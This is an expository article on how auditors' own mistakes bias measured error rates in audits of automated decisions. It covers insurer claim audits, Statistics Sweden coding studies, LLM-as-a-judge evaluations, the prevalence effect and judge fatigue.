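# Auditor error, blind review and adjudication in audits of automated decisions

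## What an audit of automated decisions records, and what counts as an auditor's mistake

An audit of automated decisions checks decisions that a computer system made without a person. Reviewers re-examine some of the cases and record whether the system decided each one correctly. Insurers, tax authorities, benefit agencies and online platforms run these audits, mostly with human reviewers and now also with language models. The result is usually one figure, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewers marked wrong. Reviewers make mistakes too, so this figure differs from the share of decisions that were actually wrong, although readers tend to treat the two as the same.

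Suppose a health insurer's software approved 100,000 claims last year without any employee reading them. The insurer draws 2,000 of these claims at random and gives them to an auditor. Suppose 2% of the approvals were wrong, which makes 2,000 wrong approvals in all and about 40 in the sample. The insurer doesn't know this error rate and is running the audit to find it. Suppose also that the auditor catches 80% of the wrong approvals and passes 98% of the right ones.

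Without the random draw, nobody would review these files. A patient whose claim the software wrongly denies has a reason to complain, but a patient who is paid in error seldom reports it. The insurer could investigate suspicious claims, but it would learn little about other claims from the error rate among them. Financial auditors reason the same way. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, describes sampling as most useful when the auditor has no special knowledge of which items are likely to be misstated, and says every item in the population should have a chance of selection. The choice of population also limits what the audit can find, because a sample of approved claims contains no wrongful denials.

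Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, works this way at a much larger scale. Contractors for its traditional fee-for-service branch processed more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal year 2023, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a report chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Programmed checks do much of the screening, and stop claims such as exact duplicates or one for trimming 13 toenails. The law gives the contractors 30 days to pay a claim that has no defects. A separate programme, Comprehensive Error Rate Testing, then measures how much of the money should not have been paid as it was. In fiscal year 2025 this was 6.55%, or $28.8 billion.

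The *audit label* is the auditor's recorded judgement on a sampled case. Measuring the auditor's accuracy requires comparing audit labels with *reference labels*, which are judgements treated as true and usually come from an expert or a panel. The *true error rate* is the share of automated decisions that are wrong, 2% in the insurer's case. The *apparent error rate* is the share of audited decisions that the auditor marks wrong. *Auditor sensitivity* is the share of wrong decisions that the auditor marks wrong, and *auditor specificity* is the share of right decisions that the auditor marks right. The insurer's auditor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, so it passes one in five wrong approvals and marks two in every hundred right approvals as wrong.

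### Sampling error and auditor error

Even if the auditor never erred, the 2,000 sampled claims would rarely contain exactly 40 wrong approvals, because chance decides which claims are sampled. For a true error rate *p* and a sample of *n* claims, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 2,000, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points, and about 95 samples in 100 would give a rate between 1.4% and 2.6%. A sample of 20,000 narrows the range to roughly 1.8% to 2.2%. If the auditor read all 100,000 claims, there would be no sampling error.

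Even if the real auditor read all 100,000 claims, they would still pass about 400 of the 2,000 wrong approvals and mark about 1,960 of the 98,000 right ones as wrong. A bigger sample narrows the interval around the estimated error rate but does not remove its bias, which depends on both kinds of mistake and on the true error rate. The usual margin of error does not include this bias, because the formula above has no term for the auditor's mistakes.

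The PCAOB makes the same distinction between what it calls sampling risk and nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the possibility that the auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one the same test would have produced if applied to every item. It falls as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong, including an auditor examining a faulty document and missing the fault.

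### Giving an outcome and giving a verdict

An auditor records one of two things, depending on the audit form. On some forms, the auditor states the outcome that the case should have had, and a clerk or a script then compares this answer with the system's. On others, the auditor sees the system's decision and marks it right or wrong. Auditors are prone to different mistakes in the two tasks.

A policy pays for ten physiotherapy sessions per calendar year, and under its rules a session counts towards the year in which it took place. A patient has already had ten sessions in 2025 when she goes for another on 29 December. The clinic dates its invoice 3 January 2026. The insurer's software uses the invoice date, so it books the session as the first of 2026 and wrongly approves the claim.

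An auditor whose task is to give the outcome should write "deny". If the auditor also goes by the invoice date, the answer will be "approve", which matches the system's decision, and the wrong approval will be counted as correct. An unsure auditor might instead write "ask the clinic for its treatment record". That is also the wrong outcome, but because it differs from "approve", the system's decision will correctly be counted as wrong. When a case has more than two possible outcomes, an auditor can therefore be less accurate about outcomes than about whether the system erred. The audit also needs a rule, set beforehand, for which differences count as errors, such as whether an auditor who writes "approve, but pay €20 less" has found one.

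An auditor asked for a verdict on the approval may see its stated ground, "session 1 of 10", and mark it right because one is less than ten, without looking up the date of treatment. An auditor can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the patient had used only eight sessions in 2025, the claim would have been payable whichever date the software read. An auditor who noticed the wrong date might still mark the approval wrong because of a justified objection to the software's reasoning. The form should therefore specify whether the verdict concerns the outcome or the reasoning. Only a verdict on the outcome can be reached in a blind audit, where the auditor judges the case without seeing the system's decision.

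### When the rules do not settle the case

All of these are mistakes in the ordinary sense, because the policy contains a rule that decides the claim. If the policy left out the sentence about the date of treatment and promised only "ten sessions a year", two careful auditors could disagree about the December session without misreading anything, because one counted by treatment date and the other by invoice date. Someone with the authority to interpret the policy would have to decide what it means before either auditor could be called mistaken.

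Closer supervision can reduce auditors' slips under a clear rule, but it does little for differences of opinion under a vague one, where the remedy is for the insurer to rewrite the rule. The data don't distinguish the two, because both appear as an audit label that differs from the reference label.

Statistical offices met this problem decades ago in coding, the work of turning written answers such as "brain surgeon" into numbers from a fixed list of occupations or industries. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reported that coders were solely responsible for only about 24% of the industry coding errors found in an evaluation of the Swedish Labour Force Survey. Most errors came from the list of codes or from the aids that coders used to apply it. For the 1975 census, the office merged some occupations that coders could not reliably tell apart,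 such as chemists and physicists, and made more use of categories for vague answers. The error rate for occupation fell from 13.5% in the 1970 census to almost 8%. Coders also had fewer variables to handle in 1975, so the category changes do not explain all of the improvement, but some of it probably did not come from coders taking greater care.

Lyberg defines a coding error as a code other than the true one. Experts also disagree about which code is true, so Statistics Sweden defined the true code as the one that a majority chooses when three or more experts code the same answer. For a check on the 1965 census, the office used three especially skilled coders who worked independently, and called in an expert when all three gave different answers. How often there were disagreements to settle depended on the variable. In one subsample, the three coders disagreed on only 5 of 1,152 cases when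 they coded a person's relationship to the head of household. On industry, which has a three-digit code, they agreed unanimously on 475 of 553 cases, or 86%.

Ordinary coders had disagreed with the majority's industry code in 80 of 548 cases, an error rate of 14.6%. Lyberg graded a disagreement as "very serious" if the three skilled coders were unanimous and the ordinary coder had something else, "serious" if they split two to one and the ordinary coder agreed with none of them, and "less serious" if the ordinary coder agreed with the outvoted one. He thought it dubious to charge anyone with an error in the last case, so counting all three grades together probably overstates the error rate. The same grading would suit the insurer, since an auditor who contradicts a unanimous panel on the December session has most likely made a mistake, whereas one who sides with the minority of a split panel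 may have read a vague policy differently.

A majority can also be wrong when the rule is clear. Lyberg repeats an example from the coding of causes of death, in which one instruction assigns code 111 to a certain diagnosis and a later instruction changes the code to 123 if a second diagnosis is also present. If two coders stop reading after the first instruction, they outvote the one who read on, and the error is recorded against the careful coder. Staff at the US health department tested whether poor coders generally make good ones look worse in this way and rejected the hypothesis, though Lyberg thought it must happen occasionally. In another series of tests, on the coding of occupation, a single expert judged the majority's code wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. Errors of that size hardly matter when the coding error rate is 14.6%, but in reference labels for the insurer, whose true error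 rate is 2%, they would be nearly as large as the rate being measured.

If truth is set by definition, the definition must also say what evidence the judge may use. In Lyberg's example, a dentist gives his occupation as "brain surgeon" on a questionnaire. The correct code is the one for brain surgeons, and a coder who assigns the code for dentists has made an error, because the coder's job is to classify the answer on the form. Suppose, likewise, that the clinic had put a false treatment date on its invoice. Under the Swedish convention, the software would have been right to approve the claim. An insurer that wants to know how much money it lost would call the same approval wrong, and its auditors would need the clinic's own records to detect the false date.

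Auditors also have to choose how to count cases with missing documents. MedPAC reports that Medicare counts a payment as improper when there is too little information to tell whether it was proper, and that insufficient documentation accounts for most of the errors behind the 6.55% rate. Some of those payments may well have been correct. Under PCAOB's standard, a financial auditor who cannot examine an item first asks whether counting it as misstated would change the conclusion, and considers looking for other evidence only if it would. An insurer could take either approach to its incomplete files, and its published error rate would depend on which it chose.

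### Whether auditor error is negligible

Even when the rules are settled, an auditor can overlook something plain. PCAOB concedes in *AS 2315* that this failure would make the procedure ineffective even if the auditor examined every item. In the next sentence, however, it says that adequate planning, supervision and proper conduct of the firm's practice can reduce nonsampling risk, which includes such failures, to "a negligible level". The paragraph does not quantify "negligible" or ask the auditor to measure anything. PCAOB (2024) kept the sentence when it overhauled its standards on quality control, and the amended paragraph, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, loses little more than a cross-reference. In a footnote to the standard's appendix, whose wording it amended for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2010, PCAOB went further and assumed that the risk was negligible,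 given the quality controls in effect.

This is more defensible in a financial audit than at the insurer. The financial auditor combines the sample with other evidence and mostly wants to know whether errors stay below a tolerable limit. For tests of a company's internal controls, the PCAOB gives 5% and 10% as illustrations of that limit. A few overlooked items will often leave the auditor's conclusion unchanged, but they matter more to the insurer because it wants to know the error rate itself, which is small.

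Adequate planning and supervision also cannot be assumed. PCAOB inspectors found that in about 40% of the company audits they reviewed in 2022, the auditor had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support the opinion, up from 34% the year before. An auditor can gather too little evidence without overlooking a misstatement, so the 40% is not an estimate of auditor error. It does cast doubt on the safeguards that are supposed to make such error negligible.

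The US tax authority, the IRS, makes no such assumption. It audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report, then adjusts the result for what its own examiners missed. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports in *Tax Gap* (2024) that the adjustment raised the estimate of underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014–2016. The added $133 billion, close to half of the final figure, is a statistical model's estimate of what no examiner found. GAO criticised the IRS for not having analysed why its examiners miss so much. The true amount missed could be much higher or lower, but only an enormous error in the model would make it negligible.

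Some statisticians have developed audit sampling theory that allows for auditor mistakes. Raats and Moors (2000), in *Double Checking for Two Error Types*, note that the usual methods assume, mostly implicitly, that the auditor judges every record correctly. In their approach, the auditor can miss errors or report errors that aren't there, and a second auditor rechecks part of the sample. Barnett, Haworth and Smith (2001), in *A two‐phase sampling scheme with applications to auditing*, start from a similar arrangement in British public auditing, where the National Audit Office retests some of the transactions that a client's internal auditors have already tested.

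Both approaches still need a final judge. Raats and Moors assume that the second auditor never errs, as does *A Mixed Model for Double Checking Fallible Auditors*, by Raats, Moors and van der Genugten. Barnett and colleagues describe external auditors such as the National Audit Office as the final arbiters of whether a transaction is in error. This again settles the truth by definition, with an office in place of the Swedish majority. Lyberg had doubts about any such judge. When expert coders for the 1970 Swedish census coded the same material a second time, they disagreed with their own earlier codes often enough to disturb him, because these same people produced the "true" codes. He concluded that there are no experts in complex coding, if an expert is someone who always gets the code right.

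## How auditors' mistakes distort a measured error rate

Suppose the insurer's policy determines whether each approval is right or wrong, so that only the auditor's mistakes matter. A sample of 2,000 approved claims contains about 40 wrong approvals, and the auditor catches 80% of them, or 32. The auditor also marks 2% of the 1,960 correct approvals as wrong, which adds about 39. The insurer therefore counts about 71 errors and reports an error rate of 3.56%, when the true rate is 2%.

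| | Auditor marks wrong | Auditor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Right approvals | 39 | 1,921 | 1,960 |
| All approvals | 71 | 1,929 | 2,000 |

About 55% of the flagged approvals were correct, so if the insurer demanded its money back on all 71 claims, it would be wrong about most of them.

With *p* for the true error rate, Se for auditor sensitivity and Sp for auditor specificity, the calculation is:

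apparent error rate = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp)

The first product is the share of decisions that are wrong and caught, and the second is the share that are right but flagged. For the insurer, their sum is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0356. Epidemiologists use the same formula when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, warn that many published studies are biased because they report the share of positive tests without correcting it.

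### Why false alarms dominate when errors are rare

The insurer's software makes 49 correct approvals for every wrong one, so the auditor has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss an error. Wrongly flagging 2% of 1,960 correct approvals produces about 39 false alarms, while missing 20% of 40 wrong approvals leaves only eight errors undetected.

A study of tuberculosis testing, *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, gives similar counts per thousand people. Losing ten percentage points of specificity produces 80 more false positives if 20% of the people are infected, but only 20 more if 80% are. Gaining ten points of sensitivity finds 20 more infections in the first group and 80 more in the second. At the insurer's error rate of 2%, losing ten points of specificity adds 98 false alarms per thousand claims, while gaining ten points of sensitivity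 catches two more errors.

An auditor who gets better at catching errors can therefore produce a less accurate error rate. If training raised the auditor's sensitivity from 80% to 100% without changing specificity, the apparent rate would rise from 3.56% to 3.96%, further from the truth. Raising specificity by one point to 99%, with sensitivity still at 80%, would lower the apparent rate to 2.58%. Even if the software never made a mistake, this auditor would mark 2% of its approvals as wrong, so a manager who set a target of 1% could not expect to meet it by improving the software.

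### Where the two mistakes cancel

As the true error rate rises, the auditor has more errors to miss and fewer right decisions to flag. The apparent rate equals the true rate when misses and false alarms are equally common, that is, when *p* × (1 − Se) = (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp). Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

For the insurer's auditor, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true error rate is 0.02/0.22, or about 9.1%. At that rate the sample would contain 182 wrong approvals. The auditor would miss 36 of them and flag 36 right ones. The audit overstates error rates below 9.1% and understates those above it. If the software were wrong on 20% of claims, the insurer would report 17.6%.

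*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for language models that grade other models' answers. In its example, the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, so its mistakes cancel out when a quarter of the answers are incorrect.

The effect also appears in real data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so its false matches and missed matches cancel out when the true match rate is about 20%. Among pairs of AI reviewers, it found matches at about that rate, and correcting for its mistakes changed the figure by less than one percentage point. Where at least one reviewer was human, it found matches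 in only 5% to 8% of pairs. The correction mattered more there, because a true rate of about 2% would produce a measured rate of 5% with this model.

A single survey can overstate some rates and understate others. *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* describes a simulated test for many variants of an infection at once, with 80% sensitivity and 99.75% specificity. Despite the low false positive rate, the test overstated the prevalence of most variants, because most were very rare, and understated that of the more common ones. The insurer would have the same problem if it broke its results down by type of claim. Suppose the software is wrong on 1% of physiotherapy claims and 15% of hospital claims. An auditor with the usual accuracy on both would report 2.8% and 13.7%, so a fifteenfold difference would look like a fivefold one.

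### A good figure from a bad audit

Suppose the insurer gives the same 2,000 claims to a more lenient auditor, who catches only 50% of wrong approvals but passes 99.5% of right ones. This auditor flags 20 wrong approvals and about ten right ones, for an apparent error rate of 1.49%. That is about half a percentage point below the true rate, whereas the original auditor's figure was off by more than one and a half points. But the lenient auditor misses 20 wrong approvals, and the original auditor missed only eight. The original auditor is therefore more useful to an insurer that wants to recover its money or learn what its software gets wrong, despite giving a less accurate error rate.

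A more extreme case is an auditor who never opens a file and marks one claim in 50 wrong at random. The expected total is 40 claims, an error rate of exactly 2%, but on average fewer than one of those 40 is a wrong approval. Anyone who knew last year's figure could produce a believable one for this year this way. A plausible or even correct total is therefore no evidence of a good audit.

A very low total can be just as uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of automated agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero reveals nothing about the true rate unless people have checked independently. That is right if nobody knows the model's sensitivity, since there would be no flags whether the agents made no errors or the model missed them all.

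The paper also claims that any rate above zero from such a judge is a large undercount, but this is true only if the judge rarely flags sound work. A judge with a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 98% would report an error rate of 2.36% for the insurer's claims, which is slightly above their true error rate.

### Why a larger sample does not help

The conventional 95% interval doesn't account for the auditor's mistakes, so a larger sample only narrows it around the wrong rate. With a typical result of 3.56%, the interval would run from about 1.9% to 5.2% for 500 claims, from 2.7% to 4.4% for 2,000, and from 3.3% to 3.8% for 20,000. Only the first of these includes the true rate of 2%, and only because it is so wide. Slightly more than half of all samples of 500 would give an interval that contains 2%, but only about one in fifty samples of 2,000 would.

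In a simulation for *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It*, David Goldberg, who worked on search at eBay, assumed that 70% of images contained a pet and that judges correctly labelled 90% of the images with pets and 95% of those without. In samples of 1,000 images, the judges labelled an average of 64% as containing a pet. The usual margin of error, three points either way, did not reach the true 70%. In another simulation, Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2018), in *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, found that the conventional 95% interval contained the true value only 5% of the time.

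### Comparing two systems

It is tempting to think that the bias matters less in comparisons, because it affects both systems. This is partly true when the auditor is equally accurate on both. The formula for the apparent error rate can also take this form, which appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

apparent error rate = (1 − Sp) + *p* × (Se + Sp − 1)

The term (1 − Sp) is the same for both systems, so it cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from the other. The measured difference is therefore the true difference multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1), which is 0.78 for the insurer's auditor.

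Suppose a rival program wrongly approves 4% of claims. The auditor would report 3.56% for the current software and 5.12% for the rival, a gap of 1.56 points instead of the true 2. The ranking is correct, but the rival appears to make only 44% more errors when it actually makes twice as many. The lenient auditor has a factor of 0.495 and would roughly halve the gap. The factor is zero for the auditor who flags claims at random, so every system would appear to have the same error rate.

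Equal accuracy is a strong assumption, because an auditor's sensitivity depends on which errors there are to find. Simulations often leave this out. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026), for example, gives moderators one fixed rate for catching counterfeit listings and another for false alarms, as a first approximation. Suppose the insurer's auditor catches 90% of duplicate payments but only 30% of sessions booked to the wrong year, because the auditor also tends to go by the invoice date. If five-sixths of the current software's errors are duplicates and the rest are wrong years, the auditor catches 80% of them. If a rival program makes only wrong-year errors, the auditor catches 30%.

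Now suppose this rival software is wrong on 3% of claims and the current software on 2%, and that the auditor passes 98% of the correct approvals from each.

| Per 2,000 claims | Current software | Rival program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 40 | 60 |
| Caught by the auditor | 32 | 18 |
| Right approvals flagged | 39 | 39 |
| Apparent error rate | 3.56% | 2.84% |

The rival makes 50% more errors but looks better. The ranking reverses whenever the auditor catches fewer than about 54% of the rival's errors. This could easily happen if the rival had learned from the auditor's past decisions, because it would also have learned the auditor's mistakes.

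A larger sample again makes matters worse. With 2,000 claims per program, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.72 points, and a careful analyst would hesitate to choose between the programs. With 20,000 claims per program, the gap is more than four standard errors wide, and the insurer would confidently buy the worse one.

A much smaller difference in specificity can also mislead. Suppose both programs are wrong on 2% of claims and the auditor catches 80% of each program's errors. But the auditor passes 98% of one program's correct approvals and 97% of the other's, perhaps because the second program explains itself badly. The insurer would report error rates of 3.56% and 4.54% for two equally good programs.

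Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's accuracy can vary between systems. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and other models judged their answers. On biology questions, the factor (Se + Sp − 1) for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where it may have been no better than guessing. A judge from the Gemma family showed a similar gap, with 0.53 on Qwen's answers and 0.18 on Gemma's. Leniency towards related models cannot fully explain this gap, because Mistral Large, which is not a Gemma model, showed it too.

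On mathematics the factors were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40 for Mistral Large, but its verdicts still ranked the two models in the wrong order. They put one model 4.6 percentage points behind the other when it was actually 0.3 points more accurate. The reversal itself matters little because the models were practically tied. The more serious problem is that the verdicts showed a gap of several points where there was almost none.

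### eBay's comparison of search results

Goldberg was also most worried about comparisons. Developers try many algorithms and keep those that human judges score higher, so they may mistake noise in the judging for progress. Goldberg and colleagues give an example from eBay's search engine, which changed constantly. An outside firm judged whether the top three results were relevant for 3,426 searches from January 2015 and 6,868 from February. Its judges found 62.6% of results relevant for January and 63.85% for February. A conventional test gave a *p*-value of 0.011, meaning that if nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 90.

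An in-house expert then rejudged 143 of the results. The outside judges had agreed with the expert on 43 of the 59 results the expert found relevant and 67 of the 84 the expert found irrelevant. After correcting for these mistakes, Goldberg and colleagues estimated relevance at 80.5% and 82.8%. The correction widened the gap, as expected from the shrinkage factor, but also raised the *p*-value to 0.841. They concluded that the apparent improvement was illusory.

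The example doesn't fully support this claim. By the paper's own derivation, judge error doesn't change the significance of a comparison if the judges' accuracy is known exactly and is the same in both rounds. All the added uncertainty therefore comes from estimating that accuracy from only 143 results. But the test treats this uncertainty as independent for January and February, even though both months use the same estimate. If the judges were equally accurate in both months, an error in the estimate would shift both figures in the same direction and could not turn a rise into a fall, so the *p*-value should have stayed close to its original value.

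The starting value is also doubtful, because the test uses the spread of scores between searches but divides by the number of results, which is three times the number of searches. Dividing by the number of searches gives a *p*-value of about 0.15, so the change may not have been significant in the first place.

Judge error could still have produced the whole gap, because the firm may have used different judges in February. With relevance unchanged at 80.5%, judges who recognised 74.5% of relevant results instead of 72.9% would have produced the same gap. An expert check with 59 relevant results has a margin of error of about 11 points on the recognition rate, far too wide to detect a 1.6-point difference.

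## Why careful auditors still make mistakes

People often give a different answer when they judge the same material a second time, even when they haven't been shown a machine's decision. The accuracy of the outside firm that graded eBay's search results could therefore have changed between January and February with the same judges.

### Inconsistency

Statistics Sweden tested whether coders were consistent with themselves after its 1965 census. Three coders coded the same material twice, three weeks apart, and Lyberg counted the share of cases on which each coder's two codes differed. The later test, in which the 1970 experts contradicted their own earlier codes, involved five people and samples of 300 to 1,000 cases. Lyberg writes that some coders change their code on more than 10% of cases when they code the same material again, and he links this to the complexity of the variable.

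People who grade web pages for search engines can be even less consistent. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, cite an experiment by Scholer and colleagues in which judges graded a near-identical copy of a document they had already graded for the same topic. The judges gave the copy a different label 15% to 24% of the time.

How consistently people repeat their own judgments depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one specialist corrected the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents and made the same choice at least 99% of the time when a stock phrase recurred weeks or months later. The specialist treats this as an upper bound, because repeated phrases are the easiest to be consistent about. The two annotators for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had the vaguer task of judging whether a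 rhetorical habit in research papers was annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, the first kept 61 labels and the second kept 67. The second also found 5.6% of one group of items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the next, on a different day. In an audit, that shift would look like a near doubling of the error rate.

A repeat test reveals only the mistakes that an auditor does not make every time. If the insurer's auditor erred purely at random, they would change about 90 verdicts on a second reading of the same 2,000 claims. An auditor who misread the policy the same way each time would change no verdicts but would be just as inaccurate.

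### The prevalence effect

An auditor who checks the decisions of good software seldom finds an error. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Much of the evidence comes from visual search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the experimenters cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%.

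Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, looked for the effect in labelling work. They first reanalysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into blasts (cancerous cells) and other cells. The students knew what share of blasts to expect in each block of pictures and received no feedback. When 10% of the pictures showed a blast, they missed 51.1% of the blasts. As blasts became more common, students missed a smaller share of them but mistook other cells for blasts more often.

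An auditor can miss a wrong approval even while paying full attention. Suppose an auditor notices an odd date on a claim, and odd dates are four times as common among wrong approvals as among right ones. At the insurer's error rate of 2%, this approval has about a 7.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 80% if half of all approvals were wrong. An auditor who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore accept the approval, and will miss every wrong approval whose only warning sign is an odd date.

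Psychologists separate how well a person can tell targets from other items, written d′, from how much evidence the person demands before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, mostly with targets on 2% to 5% of trials. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but rarity had no reliable effect on d′. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

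The insurer's auditor has a d′ of about 2.9, on the usual assumption of two normal curves of equal width. This auditor could produce any row of the following table just by requiring more or less evidence before marking an approval wrong.

| Evidence demanded | Sensitivity | Specificity | Apparent error rate (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less | 93% | 93% | 9.1% |
| As assumed so far | 80% | 98% | 3.6% |
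| More | 63% | 99.5% | 1.8% |

The prevalence effect shifts an auditor's results toward the lower rows of the table. Like the lenient auditor, the auditor then misses more errors but estimates the error rate more accurately.

How much auditors' judgments shift when the thing they are looking for becomes rarer depends partly on feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly laboratory technologists. When participants were told after each picture whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells as the share of pictures showing them fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals shifted less. Neither group shifted significantly when they had no feedback and didn't know the share.

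Auditors seldom learn whether a verdict was correct, but just knowing that errors are rare may make them reluctant to report one. The students in the reanalysed experiments had no feedback either, and knowing that blasts were rare was enough to make them reluctant to report them. An insurer's auditor usually knows last year's error rate. Habits from other work can carry over too. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, volunteers who had just judged a run of skin images in which disease was rare, and had received feedback, stayed more reluctant to report disease in the next run.

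Without feedback, the shift sometimes goes the other way. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues with dots on a scale from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purplish dots blue. The effect is weaker and less consistent when there is a clear standard, but under a vague policy "wrong" may be as open to interpretation as "blue". An auditor who no longer finds serious errors might start marking trivial irregularities as errors, and at a 2% error rate, a few extra false alarms per hundred claims would outnumber the real errors.

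Most of these experiments involve a quick look at a picture, whereas an auditor may spend many minutes on a claim. There is little evidence on slow, deliberate file review. The study closest to an audit is probably *When experience does not promote expertise*, in which security professionals checked identity documents and failed to detect rare fakes.

Remedies are also scarce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms.

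Epping and colleagues tested a related idea with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. One in five of the images that needed labels showed a blast cell. The platform mixed in images with known answers and used them to give users feedback and rank them. When a fifth of these feedback images showed blasts, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When half of the feedback images showed blasts, users missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms.

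Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no. With the unbalanced feedback, the majority vote of nine users missed 28% of blasts, and the average of nine probabilities missed considerably fewer. Epping and colleagues then used the images with known answers to correct the probabilities, by fitting α and β in

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = α ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + β

where *p* is the stated probability and *f* the corrected one. Correcting each user separately backfired, and individual misses rose to about 60%. Epping and colleagues suggest that such corrections can overshoot, but an honest probability from one unsure person will seldom pass 50% when only one image in five is a target. Nine unsure people hold more evidence between them than any one does, yet the average of their probabilities stays low. Of the images to which the group gave a chance between 29% and 43%, about three-quarters were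 blasts. A second correction, this time of the group's average, cut misses to about 9% with false alarms near 3%.

An insurer could also ask its auditors for probabilities, but it would need claims with known answers to fit the correction. Balanced feedback would probably suit the insurer less well. It suits a hospital, where missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, but it would move the insurer's auditor back up the table, towards an apparent error rate of 9.1%.

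### Fatigue, timing and order

Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft examined several hundred thousand labels from the routine evaluation of the Bing search engine. The judges who assigned the labels had passed a test, earned an hourly wage and faced regular checks. Converted to a 100-point scale, their average grade ranged from 3.8 points below the mean at night to 2.7 above it in the daytime. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so a team that had one version graded at 4 a.m. and the other at noon could easily pick the wrong one.

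Grades also rose by about 1.1 points for each hour of a session, while the judges spent less and less time on each page. Thomas and colleagues suspect that a tired judge finds it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it. A tired claims auditor who did the same would catch fewer wrong approvals late in the day, and might also raise fewer false alarms.

In April 2021, a Bing quality score that normally moved by about 0.1 points a day fell by almost 1.5 points. The score returned to normal with a fresh set of labels. The fall coincided with a religious festival in many of the countries where the affected judges lived. Thomas and colleagues thought tiredness or hunger was a plausible cause but could not confirm it.

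Earlier items also influence judgements. After a first grade of "bad", judges gave 9% more "bad" grades and 14% fewer "perfect" ones in the rest of the session, even though the pages came in random order. This effect, an example of anchoring (the pull of a judgement towards a value or answer seen beforehand), faded after about ten pages. Judgements can also shift away from earlier items. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed to deserve lower subjectivity scores.

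Judges who worked on more kinds of task in a day matched the known answers less often, by about 0.3% for each extra kind. Thomas and colleagues do not claim that switching tasks caused this, since judges who are doing badly may be more likely to switch.

More recent evidence suggests that timing affects agreement, but it is hard to interpret. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other agreed almost perfectly, with a κ of 0.98 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When they labelled it more than a day apart, κ was 33 points lower. The long gaps came mostly in later batches, when the annotators were busier with academic work, so fatigue may have contributed. But 0.98 is suspiciously high for judgements of sentiment, and annotators working at the same time may not have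 judged the tweets independently.

### Random slips and systematic mistakes

An auditor who skips a line at the end of a long day has made a random slip and would probably get the same claim right the next day. But one who wrongly believes that the invoice date decides the policy year will make the same mistake on every such claim.

Random slips do not necessarily cancel out. Lyberg notes that coding errors partly offset one another in a finished table, so the totals can be more accurate than the individual codes. In an audit of good software, however, false alarms usually outnumber misses. The Swedish Labour Force Survey had a similar problem when it measured how many people changed occupation, because a coding slip in either of two rounds could look like a change. According to Lyberg, Olofsson found in 1965 that only 40% of the recorded moves between major occupation groups were real.

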